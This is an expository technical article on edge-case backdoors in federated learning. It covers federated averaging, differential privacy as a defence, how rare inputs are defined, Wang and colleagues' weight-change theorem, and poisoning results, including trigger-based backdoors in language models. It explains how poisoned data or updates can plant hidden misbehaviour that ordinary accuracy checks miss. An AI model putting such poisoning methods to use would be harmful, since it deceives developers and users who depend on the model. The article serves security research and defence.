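# Edge-case backdoors in machine learning and their resistance to differential privacy

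## Background: backdoors, federated learning and differential privacy

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training, so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs and behaves normally on everything else. For example, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, planted a backdoor in an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images labelled with ten classes. The classifier labelled ordinary aircraft correctly, but labelled aircraft in Southwest Airlines livery as "truck". The paper introduced the term "edge-case backdoor" for a backdoor triggered by natural but rare inputs.

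A backdoor's trigger is the feature of an input that sets it off. In many attacks the attacker has to add the trigger to the input. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) describes the original attack on images, which puts a small pattern in the corner of a picture. A trigger can also be something already in the scene, such as the airline's livery. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a car's colour, in a model that classifies all green cars as birds. With such a trigger, nobody has to tamper with a photograph once the model is in use.

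Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy, which many papers call main-task accuracy or utility, is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data. The attack success rate is the share of triggering inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary test pictures right and labels 80 of 100 pictures of Southwest aircraft as trucks, as the attacker intended, its clean accuracy is 90% and the attack success rate is 80%. The attacker wants both to be high, whereas cruder sabotage degrades the model on all inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "availability poisoning" and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it.

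### Training across many clients

An attacker needs some influence over training to plant a backdoor. One way to get it is through public data, since even an attacker with little money could, according to NIST, control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Edge-case backdoors, however, come from research on federated learning, where outsiders take part in training by design.

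In federated learning, many clients compute model updates on their own data and a server combines them. The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term along with the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random set S of clients and sends them the current model parameters w, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. Client i starts from w, trains for a while on its own nᵢ examples and sends back its new parameters wᵢ. The difference wᵢ − w is the client's update. The server then computes the next model, w′, as

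w′ = w + Σ (nᵢ / N) · (wᵢ − w),

where the sum runs over the clients in S and N is the number of examples that those clients hold between them. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Federated learning on phones is much larger in scale. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a population of at least a million, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A single malicious phone may therefore take part only once, while a malicious hospital in a group of ten would probably take part in most rounds.

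Federated learning is designed to keep training data from the server, because the data may include everything a person types, including passwords and private messages. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Clients still have to place some trust in the server, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledge. These privacy protections also make it harder to keep backdoors out. The server's operators cannot search the training data for a photograph of a Southwest aircraft labeled "truck", and under secure aggregation they cannot examine a single client's update either.

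An attacker who controls a client can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training examples, for instance by adding mislabelled aircraft, and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update and can send the server any numbers, including an update far larger than honest training would produce. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) point out in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that model poisoning can achieve whatever data poisoning can, since the attacker can directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. Data poisoning probably can't achieve everything model poisoning can, though Avent and colleagues knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning requires less of the attacker, and they suggest that far more clients may be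 vulnerable to it.

Wang and colleagues call data poisoning "black-box" and model poisoning "white-box", whereas the survey uses those terms to describe whether the attacker can inspect the model's parameters.

### The definition of differential privacy

Federated learning leaves the raw data where they are, but a trained model can still reveal some of them. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. Differential privacy (DP) limits such leaks. It is a property of a randomised training procedure, not of any one model the procedure produces.

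Call the procedure M. Let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ by one unit of data, such as one training example that is in D and missing from D′. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and every set A of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

An outcome here is a trained model, and A can be any set of models, such as all those that classify a particular Southwest aircraft as a truck. Adding or removing one example can then raise the probability of getting a model in A by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small additive term δ.

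ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If both ε and δ were zero, the data would have no influence on the model, so training would be pointless. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so the probability of an outcome can rise from 1% to at most 2.7%, ignoring δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same outcome could become almost certain.

That makes it a little surprising that practitioners often accept ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners, calls ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee, ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, and anything above 10 weak to no formal protection. Its example of a deployed system is a Spanish-language model for Google's phone keyboard, with ε = 8.9. These tiers are judgements about privacy, based on the formula, the values used in real systems and how well models have held up in privacy experiments.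 There is no obvious reason why the same cut-offs should suit defences against poisoning.

Abadi and colleagues describe δ as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may break, and want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of examples. This limit guards against a worst case in which the procedure exposes each record outright with probability δ. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that would expose one record per training run on average. The noise that DP training normally uses does not fail so abruptly.

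Authors also define neighbouring datasets differently. Abadi and colleagues add or remove one example, while Jagielski and colleagues replace one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a given ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee when it covers replacements.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a small random group of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers (one per parameter) that gives the direction in which the error on that example rises fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues adapted to deep networks, also clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

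Suppose a toy model has two parameters, the group contains three examples, and C is 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Example 3 might be a photograph whose label is very different from the model's current prediction. Clipping shortens its gradient to a tenth of its length without changing its direction. The other two gradients are already within the bound, so they don't change. After clipping, the three gradients add up to (1.5, 0.4). Without clipping, the sum would have been (6.9, 7.6), nearly all of it from example 3.

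The program then adds noise to the sum. For each parameter, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise level. Suppose σ = 1 and the draw is (−0.6, 0.5), which makes the noisy sum (0.9, 0.9). Dividing by the number of examples, three, gives (0.3, 0.3), so with a learning rate of 0.1 both parameters go down by 0.03.

In this toy case the noise is about as large as the signal. Real training uses much larger groups, so the sum of the gradients can grow while the noise stays the same size.

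Clipping must come before adding noise because a neural network's gradients have no known upper limit, and without a limit we can't determine how much noise is enough. Clipping ensures that no example can shift the sum of the gradients by more than C, so noise on the scale of C can hide whether any particular example was included. Jagielski and colleagues point out that clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee.

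Every step uses the data again and so adds to the privacy loss. An accounting method calculates the total ε from the noise level, the share of the data in each group and the number of steps. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, groups of 1% of the data and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with their own method, while an earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same noise. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on what training can leak. Researchers use the term "weak DP" for clipping and adding a little noise without achieving a meaningful ε.

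### Whose data, and whose noise

So far, the unit of data has been a single training example, which gives record-level DP. That can be too narrow when one person contributes many records. *The Local Model*, a page by the open-source privacy project OpenDP, uses the example of a dataset of taxi trips, which may contain many trips by one person. Protecting each trip hides whether that trip took place, but it might still reveal roughly how often the person takes a taxi. Protecting all of a person's trips together also hides whether they took any taxis at all.

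In federated learning the corresponding choice is client-level DP, in which neighbouring datasets differ by everything that one client contributes. The usual method adapts DP-SGD by clipping each client's whole update, wᵢ − w, and adding noise to the sum of the clipped updates. A record-level guarantee can become much weaker when converted to user level. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case in which each user supplies up to 20 examples, so a record-level ε of 2 becomes a user-level ε of 40. The choice of unit also changes how an attacker is counted, so a malicious phone with 500 mislabelled photographs is 500 units under record-level DP but one unit under client-level DP.

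Central and local DP differ in who adds the noise. In central DP, the server adds it after combining the updates, so clients have to trust the server to do this properly. In local DP, each client adds noise before sending its update. This requires less trust but usually reduces accuracy more, because every client's noise ends up in the average. A client under an attacker's control can also skip the noise, and Naseri and colleagues test this case, among others.

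"Local DP" has two meanings in this literature. In the strict sense, which Avent and colleagues use, the noise must make any two datasets a client might hold hard to tell apart. Naseri and colleagues instead have each client run DP-SGD on its own examples. This protects individual records on a client's device but not the client as a whole, so the ε values from their local and central experiments measure different things.

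### Why a privacy tool might stop poisoning

Differential privacy (DP) was first developed to protect people in databases. The argument for using it against poisoning is that the two problems are similar. To protect a person's data, training must give much the same result whether or not that data is included. If that person is an attacker, the result is therefore much the same with or without the attack. For data poisoning, Avent and colleagues give the intuition that an attacker who controls just a handful of examples can only slightly change the probability that training produces a given model.

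The way DP works also suggests that it should limit backdoors. Clipping cuts even an enormous update from a malicious client down to the maximum length allowed for every client, and the noise then obscures what remains. Naseri and colleagues started with this expectation for both central DP, which limits the influence of a whole participant, and local DP, which limits that of single records.

Differential privacy is appealing as a defense partly because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker's goal, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger or inspect a client's photographs. Avent and colleagues also note that the attacker must control only a small number of devices for the guarantee to hold, and that the noise can make the model perform worse on its main task.

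## What makes an input an edge case

Wang and colleagues define edge cases by their probability. Let P_X be the distribution of inputs, so that P_X(x) is the probability of meeting the input x. A set of labelled examples (x, y) is a p-edge-case set if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every (x, y) in the set,

where p is a small number greater than zero. The labels y can be anything. A picture of a Southwest aircraft therefore qualifies whether its label is "airplane" or "truck".

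The authors exclude p = 0. An input that could never come from the distribution, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a digit reader, is out-of-distribution, and a detector can pick it out more easily than an input from the tail. However, excluding p = 0 doesn't rule out impossible inputs, because an input with probability zero satisfies P_X(x) ≤ p for any positive p. The intended condition is presumably 0 < P_X(x) ≤ p.

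The definition sets no value for p, and it limits the probability of each input separately, not their total. If a camera could take a million different pictures, all equally likely, every one would be an edge case at p = 0.000001. The problem is worse for real photographs, because almost every one is unique down to the pixel. To rank them by rarity, we need some way of treating similar pictures as neighbours.

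### Estimating rarity with a density model

For this, Wang and colleagues use a network's internal features. A classifier processes a picture in layers, and the second-to-last layer turns it into a list of numbers from which the last layer works out the class. Pictures that look alike to the network get similar lists. The authors run ordinary pictures through the network, collect the lists and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them, with as many clusters as there are classes. For ten digits, the estimated density at a list z is

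p̂(z) = π₁·N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₁₀·N(z; μ₁₀, Σ₁₀),

where each N is a normal distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and π is that cluster's weight. A picture near the middle of a cluster gets a high density, and a picture far from all ten gets a low one.

They tried this on two collections of handwritten digits. MNIST is the standard one for training and testing digit readers. ARDIS comes from some 15,000 Swedish church records written by priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They concluded that ARDIS could serve as an edge-case set because, with a network already trained on MNIST, the ARDIS digits had a much lower log density than the MNIST test digits.

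The comparison shows that ARDIS digits are unusual by the standards of MNIST. It can't show that their probability is above zero, because a normal distribution gives every input a positive density, even a photograph of a cat. The model therefore can't separate rare inputs from impossible ones. The result also depends on the network, since one that has only learned to tell digits apart may ignore whatever makes another kind of picture unusual.

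### The five example sets

Wang and colleagues put together five edge-case sets by hand, one for each of their experiments.

| Ordinary training data | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Southwest Airlines aircraft | "truck" | 784 for training, 196 for testing |
| EMNIST, handwritten digits | Sevens from ARDIS | "1" | 660 for training, of which the attacker used 66 |
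| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random | 268 for training, 132 for testing |
| Sentiment140, tweets | Positive tweets naming the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 200 for training, 120 for testing |
| Reddit posts | Openings of sentences about Athens | A next word that makes the sentence negative | One sentence, present 100 times in the attacker's data |

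The aircraft set began as 245 photographs from Google Images. The authors added copies of each one rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and did the same with the costume images. A picture of an aircraft standing on its tail is unusual whatever the livery, so some of the rarity in these two sets probably comes from the rotation.

The Athens set differs slightly from the others. One of its sentences is "Crime rate in Athens is high", where the attacker wants the model to suggest the last word. People on Reddit surely mention Athens now and then, so the whole sentence must be rare, not the name. The Athens test also used the same data that the attacker had trained on, so success there shows that the model memorised a sentence, whereas the aircraft test used new photographs.

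### Triggers that the attacker adds

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Their experiments used added patterns, but their formal definition of a trigger includes any property that an input either has or lacks. Showing a Southwest aircraft is such a property, so an edge-case backdoor would fit their definition.

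An input is an edge case, rather than an input with an added trigger, if it would exist without the attacker. A stop sign with a Post-it note on it is hard to classify. The note is an added trigger if the attacker sticks it there, but if a passer-by happens to leave one, the sign is an edge-case input for the same backdoor.

Edge cases are harder to separate from ordinary inputs in language models, because a rare word can appear in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied attackers who publish a tampered language model for other people to adapt. They inserted short strings such as "cf", "mn" and "bb" into film reviews and other texts as triggers. They avoided common words like "the" because these would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where people would notice it, and because later training would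 probably overwrite the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) applies the idea to federated learning, on the grounds that rare words do not occur in the clean training or test data.

The rarity of "cf" serves much the same purpose as rarity in an edge-case backdoor, but someone has to type "cf" into the review, so it is an added trigger.

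The case is less clear when the trigger is a real name. Kurita and colleagues also planted a backdoor with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb, Splunk and Nvidia. When they inserted the names into negative sentences, the model rated all of those sentences as positive. A real customer might also mention Splunk in a complaint, and the model would then rate the complaint as positive even though the attacker had not altered it. If such names are rare in the data, the complaint is an edge-case input, like the tweets about Lanthimos. The same backdoor can therefore respond both to inputs the attacker has altered and to natural edge-case inputs.

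Recent work on larger models mostly uses added triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, the phrase was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The string is rare, but the researchers appended it to ordinary text. Since "sudo" is a common Unix command, the string may occasionally appear in technical writing without an attacker adding it, and that text would be an edge case.

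In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They tested it with strings that resembled the trigger and counted how often the model behaved normally, a measure they call near-trigger accuracy. This measure would also be useful for edge-case backdoors, because natural categories have no sharp boundaries. It could show, for example, whether a model that misclassifies Southwest planes as trucks makes the same mistake with other brightly painted airliners.

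### Semantic backdoors

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "semantic backdoor" for a backdoor that works on unmodified digital inputs. The backdoor for green cars is one example. Another makes a model complete a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. The term also covers backdoors triggered by physical features that only the attacker can supply, such as a special hat, so the category overlaps with added triggers.

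A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the edge-case paper, asked how edge-case backdoors differed from semantic ones. The authors replied that a semantic trigger doesn't have to be rare. Aircraft against a blue sky would be a semantic trigger, but a very common one, whereas aircraft of the airline WOW are rare. On this account, an edge-case backdoor is a semantic backdoor with a rare trigger. Neves (2025), however, treats the two terms as equivalent in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*.

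The authors also suggested that cars with racing stripes, one of the triggers in the 2018 paper, had not been "edge-case enough", and that this was why simple data poisoning had worked badly with them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how rare those cars were. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 21 of them among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, along with 30 green cars and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls. They also arranged the data so that no honest client had any of these pictures.

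The striped cars were already rare by count. The attacker had only 18 of them to train on, while the Southwest set had 784 pictures, including rotated copies. The two papers also used different networks and different numbers of clients. Any of these differences might explain the weaker result as well as rarity does.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Neves sorts backdoors by how their inputs relate to the honest clients' data. An in-distribution backdoor targets a whole class in that data, for instance by labelling dogs as trucks. An edge-distribution backdoor targets unusual members of a class, such as Southwest aircraft. An out-of-distribution backdoor targets a class missing from the data. A highway crash inspired this last kind. A Tesla hit a camel, possibly because its software had never been trained on camels and misclassified the animal as a cloud of sand.

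Neves thinks this last kind is probably the hardest to notice, because developers don't think to test for the missing class. Wang and colleagues, however, exclude impossible inputs because such inputs are easier to detect. The two views are compatible, since a detector that examines each input as it arrives may well flag a camel, but a developer who checks accuracy on a test set without camels won't learn how the model handles them.

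The camel is a borderline example. It is out-of-distribution for a dataset that has no camel class, but on desert roads it is only uncommon. The pictures of Cretan costumes are also borderline. Very few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are for people, so some of these pictures may have no correct class. Under Neves's scheme they would then be out-of-distribution, even though Wang and colleagues count them as edge cases.

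### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Nobody need have tampered with the model, and Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the boundaries between classes, while a backdoor attack deliberately moves them.

It is less clear whether a natural input counts as an edge case when a model without a backdoor already misclassifies it. A network trained on MNIST can classify about 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly but only about 59% of ARDIS digits, and it often gets sevens wrong. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' description of edge cases as inputs that a model would normally classify correctly, although their own model was trained on EMNIST and may have done better on ARDIS.

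A misread seven alone therefore does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Proof requires a comparison with an honestly trained model, which Gu and colleagues build into their definition. Kurita and colleagues report such a baseline for film reviews. Even their unpoisoned model rated 4.2% of the negative sentences as positive after they inserted the trigger words.

### The reviewers' objection to the definition

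The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about semantic backdoors also found the construction of edge-case sets "loosely defined". The reviewer suspected that almost any data from outside MNIST, perhaps including CIFAR-10 photographs and even adversarially crafted images, would have a low density in the plot meant to justify using ARDIS.

The authors conceded that an attacker could use CIFAR pictures to backdoor a digit reader, but argued that this would be impractical because people are unlikely to run a digit reader on such pictures. They also agreed that building a good edge-case set was not trivial, and said they were working on it.

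So low density isn't enough to make an input an edge case. ARDIS differs from CIFAR because somebody might plausibly want a computer to read old Swedish digits. This is a judgement about how people will use the model, and neither the inequality nor the density model captures it. The objection is less of a problem for the experiments, because people could obviously give such models aircraft photographs or tweets about a film director.

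Another reviewer asked whether the example sets really had the "exponentially small measure" that one of the paper's theoretical results assumes. The authors pointed to the ARDIS plot, said they had added the same estimate for other datasets, and argued that the attacks' success was further support. This last argument is close to circular, since rarity was supposed to explain why the attacks succeed. The plot doesn't settle the question either, because it compares densities and doesn't show the total probability of all the triggering inputs.

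Both reviewers kept their positive ratings, and the conference's meta-reviewer judged the paper by Wang and colleagues technically sound. Later authors have often continued to define edge cases informally. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes them as seemingly simple inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data.

### Three meanings of "rare"

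P_X is ambiguous because an input can be rare in the population the model will be used on, in the whole training set, or in honest clients' data. Wang and colleagues write their definition as if P_X were the population distribution, but they justify the five sets by saying that the original datasets don't contain those inputs.

How often the backdoor causes errors in use depends on how rare its target inputs are in the population, which varies with where the model is used. Southwest aircraft are common at many American airports, and a program for reading Swedish archives would process almost nothing but ARDIS-style digits. The backdoor would cause errors very often for those users.

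How rare an input is in the training set affects what the model would learn about it without an attack. According to Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest aircraft, so a model trained without the attack has to rely on what it learned from other aircraft. Adding all 784 of the attacker's pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 would make Southwest aircraft about 1.5% of the total, which is not especially rare, but all of them would be mislabelled.

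A percentage can also be misleading in a very large dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, only 0.00016% of the training text, were enough to backdoor their largest model, but 100 were not.

How rare an input is among honest clients determines whether their updates correct the attacker's label. An honest client with correctly labelled pictures of Southwest aircraft pushes the model back towards "airplane" whenever it takes part in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the trigger pictures to the attacker but noted that this wasn't essential. The attack can still succeed if honest clients have similar pictures, though the model forgets the backdoor sooner.

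Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the edge-case examples with correct labels. The attack weakened as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. For the aircraft, that half was 100 pictures spread over just five of the 200 honest clients, so nearly all the others had none. For the Athens sentences, Wang and colleagues spread 40,000 positive versions among 80,000 clients, which made honest counterexamples far more common.

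## Why a rare backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact

A backdoor lowers clean accuracy only through the inputs whose answers it changes. Let E be the set of all triggering inputs and let p be their total probability, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn input belongs to E. (In the definition of an edge-case set, p was a cap on the probability of each single input.) If the backdoored model gives the same answers as an honestly trained one everywhere outside E, then

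drop in accuracy = p · (honest model's accuracy on E − backdoored model's accuracy on E) ≤ p.

Suppose one picture in 2,000 shows a Southwest aircraft, so p is 0.05%. A test set of 10,000 pictures will contain about five of them. If the clean model gets 9,000 pictures right, including those five, the backdoored model gets at least 8,995 right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.95% at worst. This drop would go unnoticed, because random variation in which pictures end up in the test set typically changes the result by about 30 pictures, six times as much. CIFAR-10's test set has no Southwest aircraft, so the measured drop there would be zero.

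A backdoor that labeled every dog a truck would be far easier to spot, because dogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 and accuracy could fall by ten percentage points. An added trigger, such as a sticker, almost never appears in ordinary test pictures, so it leaves accuracy nearly unchanged however common the underlying pictures are. A natural trigger has to be rare to have the same effect.

All this assumes that the model's outputs are unchanged outside E. That is not obvious, because a network uses the same weights for every input, so teaching it that one kind of aircraft is a truck might make it misclassify other kinds.

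### Changing one layer

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which suitable weights exist and bounds their distance from the original weights. The proof starts from adversarial examples. Suppose a network labels a picture of a Southwest aircraft "airplane", but labels it "truck" after a very slight change to the pixels. The proof changes the network's weights instead of the picture, so that the unaltered picture produces the same internal signal as the altered one did.

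The network in the theorem is fully connected. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, W, and sets any negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). Pick one layer and let x be the list that reaches it for a given input, known as the activation. For an edge-case input, let s be the amount by which the pixel changes would shift that activation. The attacker needs a new matrix W′ such that

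W′x = Wx for every clean example,

W′x = W(x + s) for every edge-case example.

The later layers stay as they were. Clean inputs therefore produce exactly their old answers, and each edge-case input produces the answer that its adversarial version used to get. Writing Δ for the change W′ − W, the conditions become

Δx = 0 for clean examples, and Δx = Ws for edge-case examples.

Now collect the activations as the rows of a matrix X. Collect the shifts as the columns of a matrix S, with a column of zeros for each clean example. All the conditions together are ΔXᵀ = WS. Many matrices Δ may satisfy this, and the smallest is

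Δ = WS(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

Multiplying by Xᵀ on the right gives WS, as required. The inverse exists only if the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The upper bound comes from multiplying the sizes of the factors. The theorem assumes that no weight matrix can lengthen a vector, so W contributes at most 1. For the same reason, a pixel change shorter than ε can't produce a shift longer than ε, so with m edge-case examples S contributes at most ε√m. The remaining factor has size 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest singular value of X, a number that approaches zero as the activations come close to being dependent. Altogether,

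‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ.

For the 784 Southwest training pictures, √m is 28. If pixel changes of length 0.01 were enough and ρ were 1, the bound would be 0.28, which is more than a quarter of the largest size the theorem allows for the layer. With a much smaller ρ, the bound would be of little use.

For the lower bound, subtract the condition for a clean example from the condition for an edge-case example. This gives Δ(x_edge − x_clean) = Ws, and therefore

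‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖Ws‖ / ‖x_edge − x_clean‖.

If the layer receives nearly the same activation for an edge-case input as for a clean one, the weights have to change a lot to separate them. Wang and colleagues use this to argue for choosing edge cases. Their printed theorem has the layer's whole output, W(x + s), in the numerator, but the proof supports only the shift, Ws.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, so that W is just a pair of weights. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the edge activation is (a, b), with b greater than zero. The attacker wants to shift the output by t on the edge input and leave it alone on the clean one. If the weights change by (d₁, d₂), then

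d₁ · 1 + d₂ · 0 = 0, so d₁ = 0,

d₁ · a + d₂ · b = t, so d₂ = t/b.

The size of the change is |t|/b, so for t = 2 it grows from 0.5 at b = 4 to 2 at b = 1 and 20 at b = 0.1. At b = 0 the task is impossible, because the output on (a, 0) is always a times the output on (1, 0).

The required change does not depend on a. One can think of a as what a Southwest aircraft shares with other aircraft, such as wings and a fuselage, and of b as what only the livery adds, which is the only part that helps the attacker. Plain distance can be misleading. An edge input at (10, 0.1) is far from (1, 0) and still needs a change of 20, while the theorem's lower bound for that case is only about 0.22.

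Real clean data don't sit exactly on one line, either. Suppose an ordinary test picture has the activation (1, 0.05). The backdoor shifts its output by 0.05 · t/b. If t = 2, the shift is 0.1 when b = 1, but 1 when b = 0.1. With the smaller b, the ordinary picture gets half the shift meant for the target, and clean accuracy may well suffer.

This calculation does not involve the edge input's probability. Rarity limits how much the attacker's chosen errors can reduce accuracy, whereas the size of the weight change depends on whether the edge input has features that clean inputs lack. Rare inputs often have such features, but a rare picture that the network represents much like clean inputs would make a poor target.

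### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that backdoored weights exist near the original ones, but not that training on mislabelled pictures would find them. An attacker in federated learning also can't install W′ directly, because the server averages the attacker's update with everyone else's.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. If each activation has 2,000 numbers, at most 2,000 examples can be independent, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. A reviewer asked whether the condition holds in practice, which prompted a test on 1,000 random MNIST digits using a network with 2,000 units in its first layer. The raw pixels did not meet the condition, with a rank of only 574, but the first layer's activations were all independent. The same layer could not meet the condition on the full training set of 60,000 digits.

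The attack works even without full independence, as long as the edge activation has some part that no combination of clean activations can reproduce. In the two-dimensional example, a thousand clean activations along the line (c, 0) would be heavily dependent on one another, but the same change of t/b would still work.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a similar result about training for a linear model and a single poisoned example that lies entirely in a direction the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is blank in every clean picture. The best-fitting weights are then the sum of two parts at right angles, one determined by the clean examples and the other by the poisoned one. The poisoned part adds nothing to the output on clean inputs, so the model's outputs on them are identical to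 those of a model trained without the poison. A picture of a Southwest aircraft doesn't meet this condition because it has much in common with pictures of other aircraft, so training on it with the wrong label also changes the weights the model uses to classify them.

Most real data vary at least slightly in every direction. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for two classes of normally distributed data. They prove, for a squared-error loss, that the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also found that clean accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because poisoned examples far from the clean data are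 easy to fit and so distort the rest of the model less. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that the best direction for an attacker is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest.

These three papers deal with added triggers, whose direction the attacker can choose. An edge-case attacker has to accept the direction of the natural pictures, so it takes experiments to find out whether that direction is good enough.

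### The experiments without a defence

For the Southwest backdoor, Wang and colleagues simulated 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The clients held different amounts and mixtures of CIFAR-10 pictures, and training started from a model that was 77.68% accurate. One attacker joined every tenth round, so 50 of the 5,000 updates over 500 rounds, or 1%, were poisoned. The attacker ran the normal training program on data that included the 784 mislabelled aircraft pictures, along with ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

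The backdoor took hold. The authors expect developers who look only at aggregate performance to miss such backdoors, which is consistent with the accuracy bound. They published these results as curves rather than a table of final values, so the exact loss of clean accuracy is hard to determine. The attack success rate is also less precise than the 196 test pictures suggest, because they are 49 photographs in four rotations each. If all four versions of a photograph tend to succeed or fail together, a measured rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

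Further experiments varied how much attackers took part. In one set of runs, attackers made up 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the 200 clients (one to ten clients) and could act only when the server happened to pick them. In another, a single attacker took part every round, or every 10, 20 or 100 rounds. The model learned the backdoor more slowly when attacks were less frequent, but still learned it gradually if training ran for long enough.

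A share of 0.5% could be one hospital out of 200, but among a million phones it means 5,000 compromised devices.

### Model size

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested that spare capacity in a model helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the CIFAR-10 network at half, normal and double width, and a tweet classifier at four sizes. In both cases the backdoor was easier to insert into larger models. Smaller models were less accurate on ordinary data, however, which is a drawback of shrinking the model as a defence.

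A model can plausibly learn a rare backdoor without losing ordinary accuracy because the backdoor can use directions in activation space that clean data hardly use. A wider layer has more of these directions because its activation vectors are longer. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalize this idea as memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way while still labelling ordinary data correctly with probability 1. If the capacity is zero, that type of model cannot learn a backdoor of the kind they study.

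The two-dimensional example has a capacity of one if the classifier uses only the sign of the output. Ordinary data fix the sign of the first weight, but the second weight can be set to give one input off the line of ordinary data either label. With two such inputs, at least one of the four combinations of labels is always impossible. Each further unused direction adds one to the capacity.

Manoj and Blum (2021) also show that, for models with unused directions, the attacker needs a sufficient number of poisoned examples rather than a sufficient fraction of the training data, so the fraction can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. Later experiments on large language models gave much the same result.

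### Honest clients with the same pictures

Wang and colleagues found on all five of their tasks that the attack weakens when honest clients hold correctly labelled edge-case examples. It still works fairly well when about 2% of honest clients hold half of the examples between them. In a further test, the attacker kept only a tenth of the examples, and about 5% of honest clients shared the rest.

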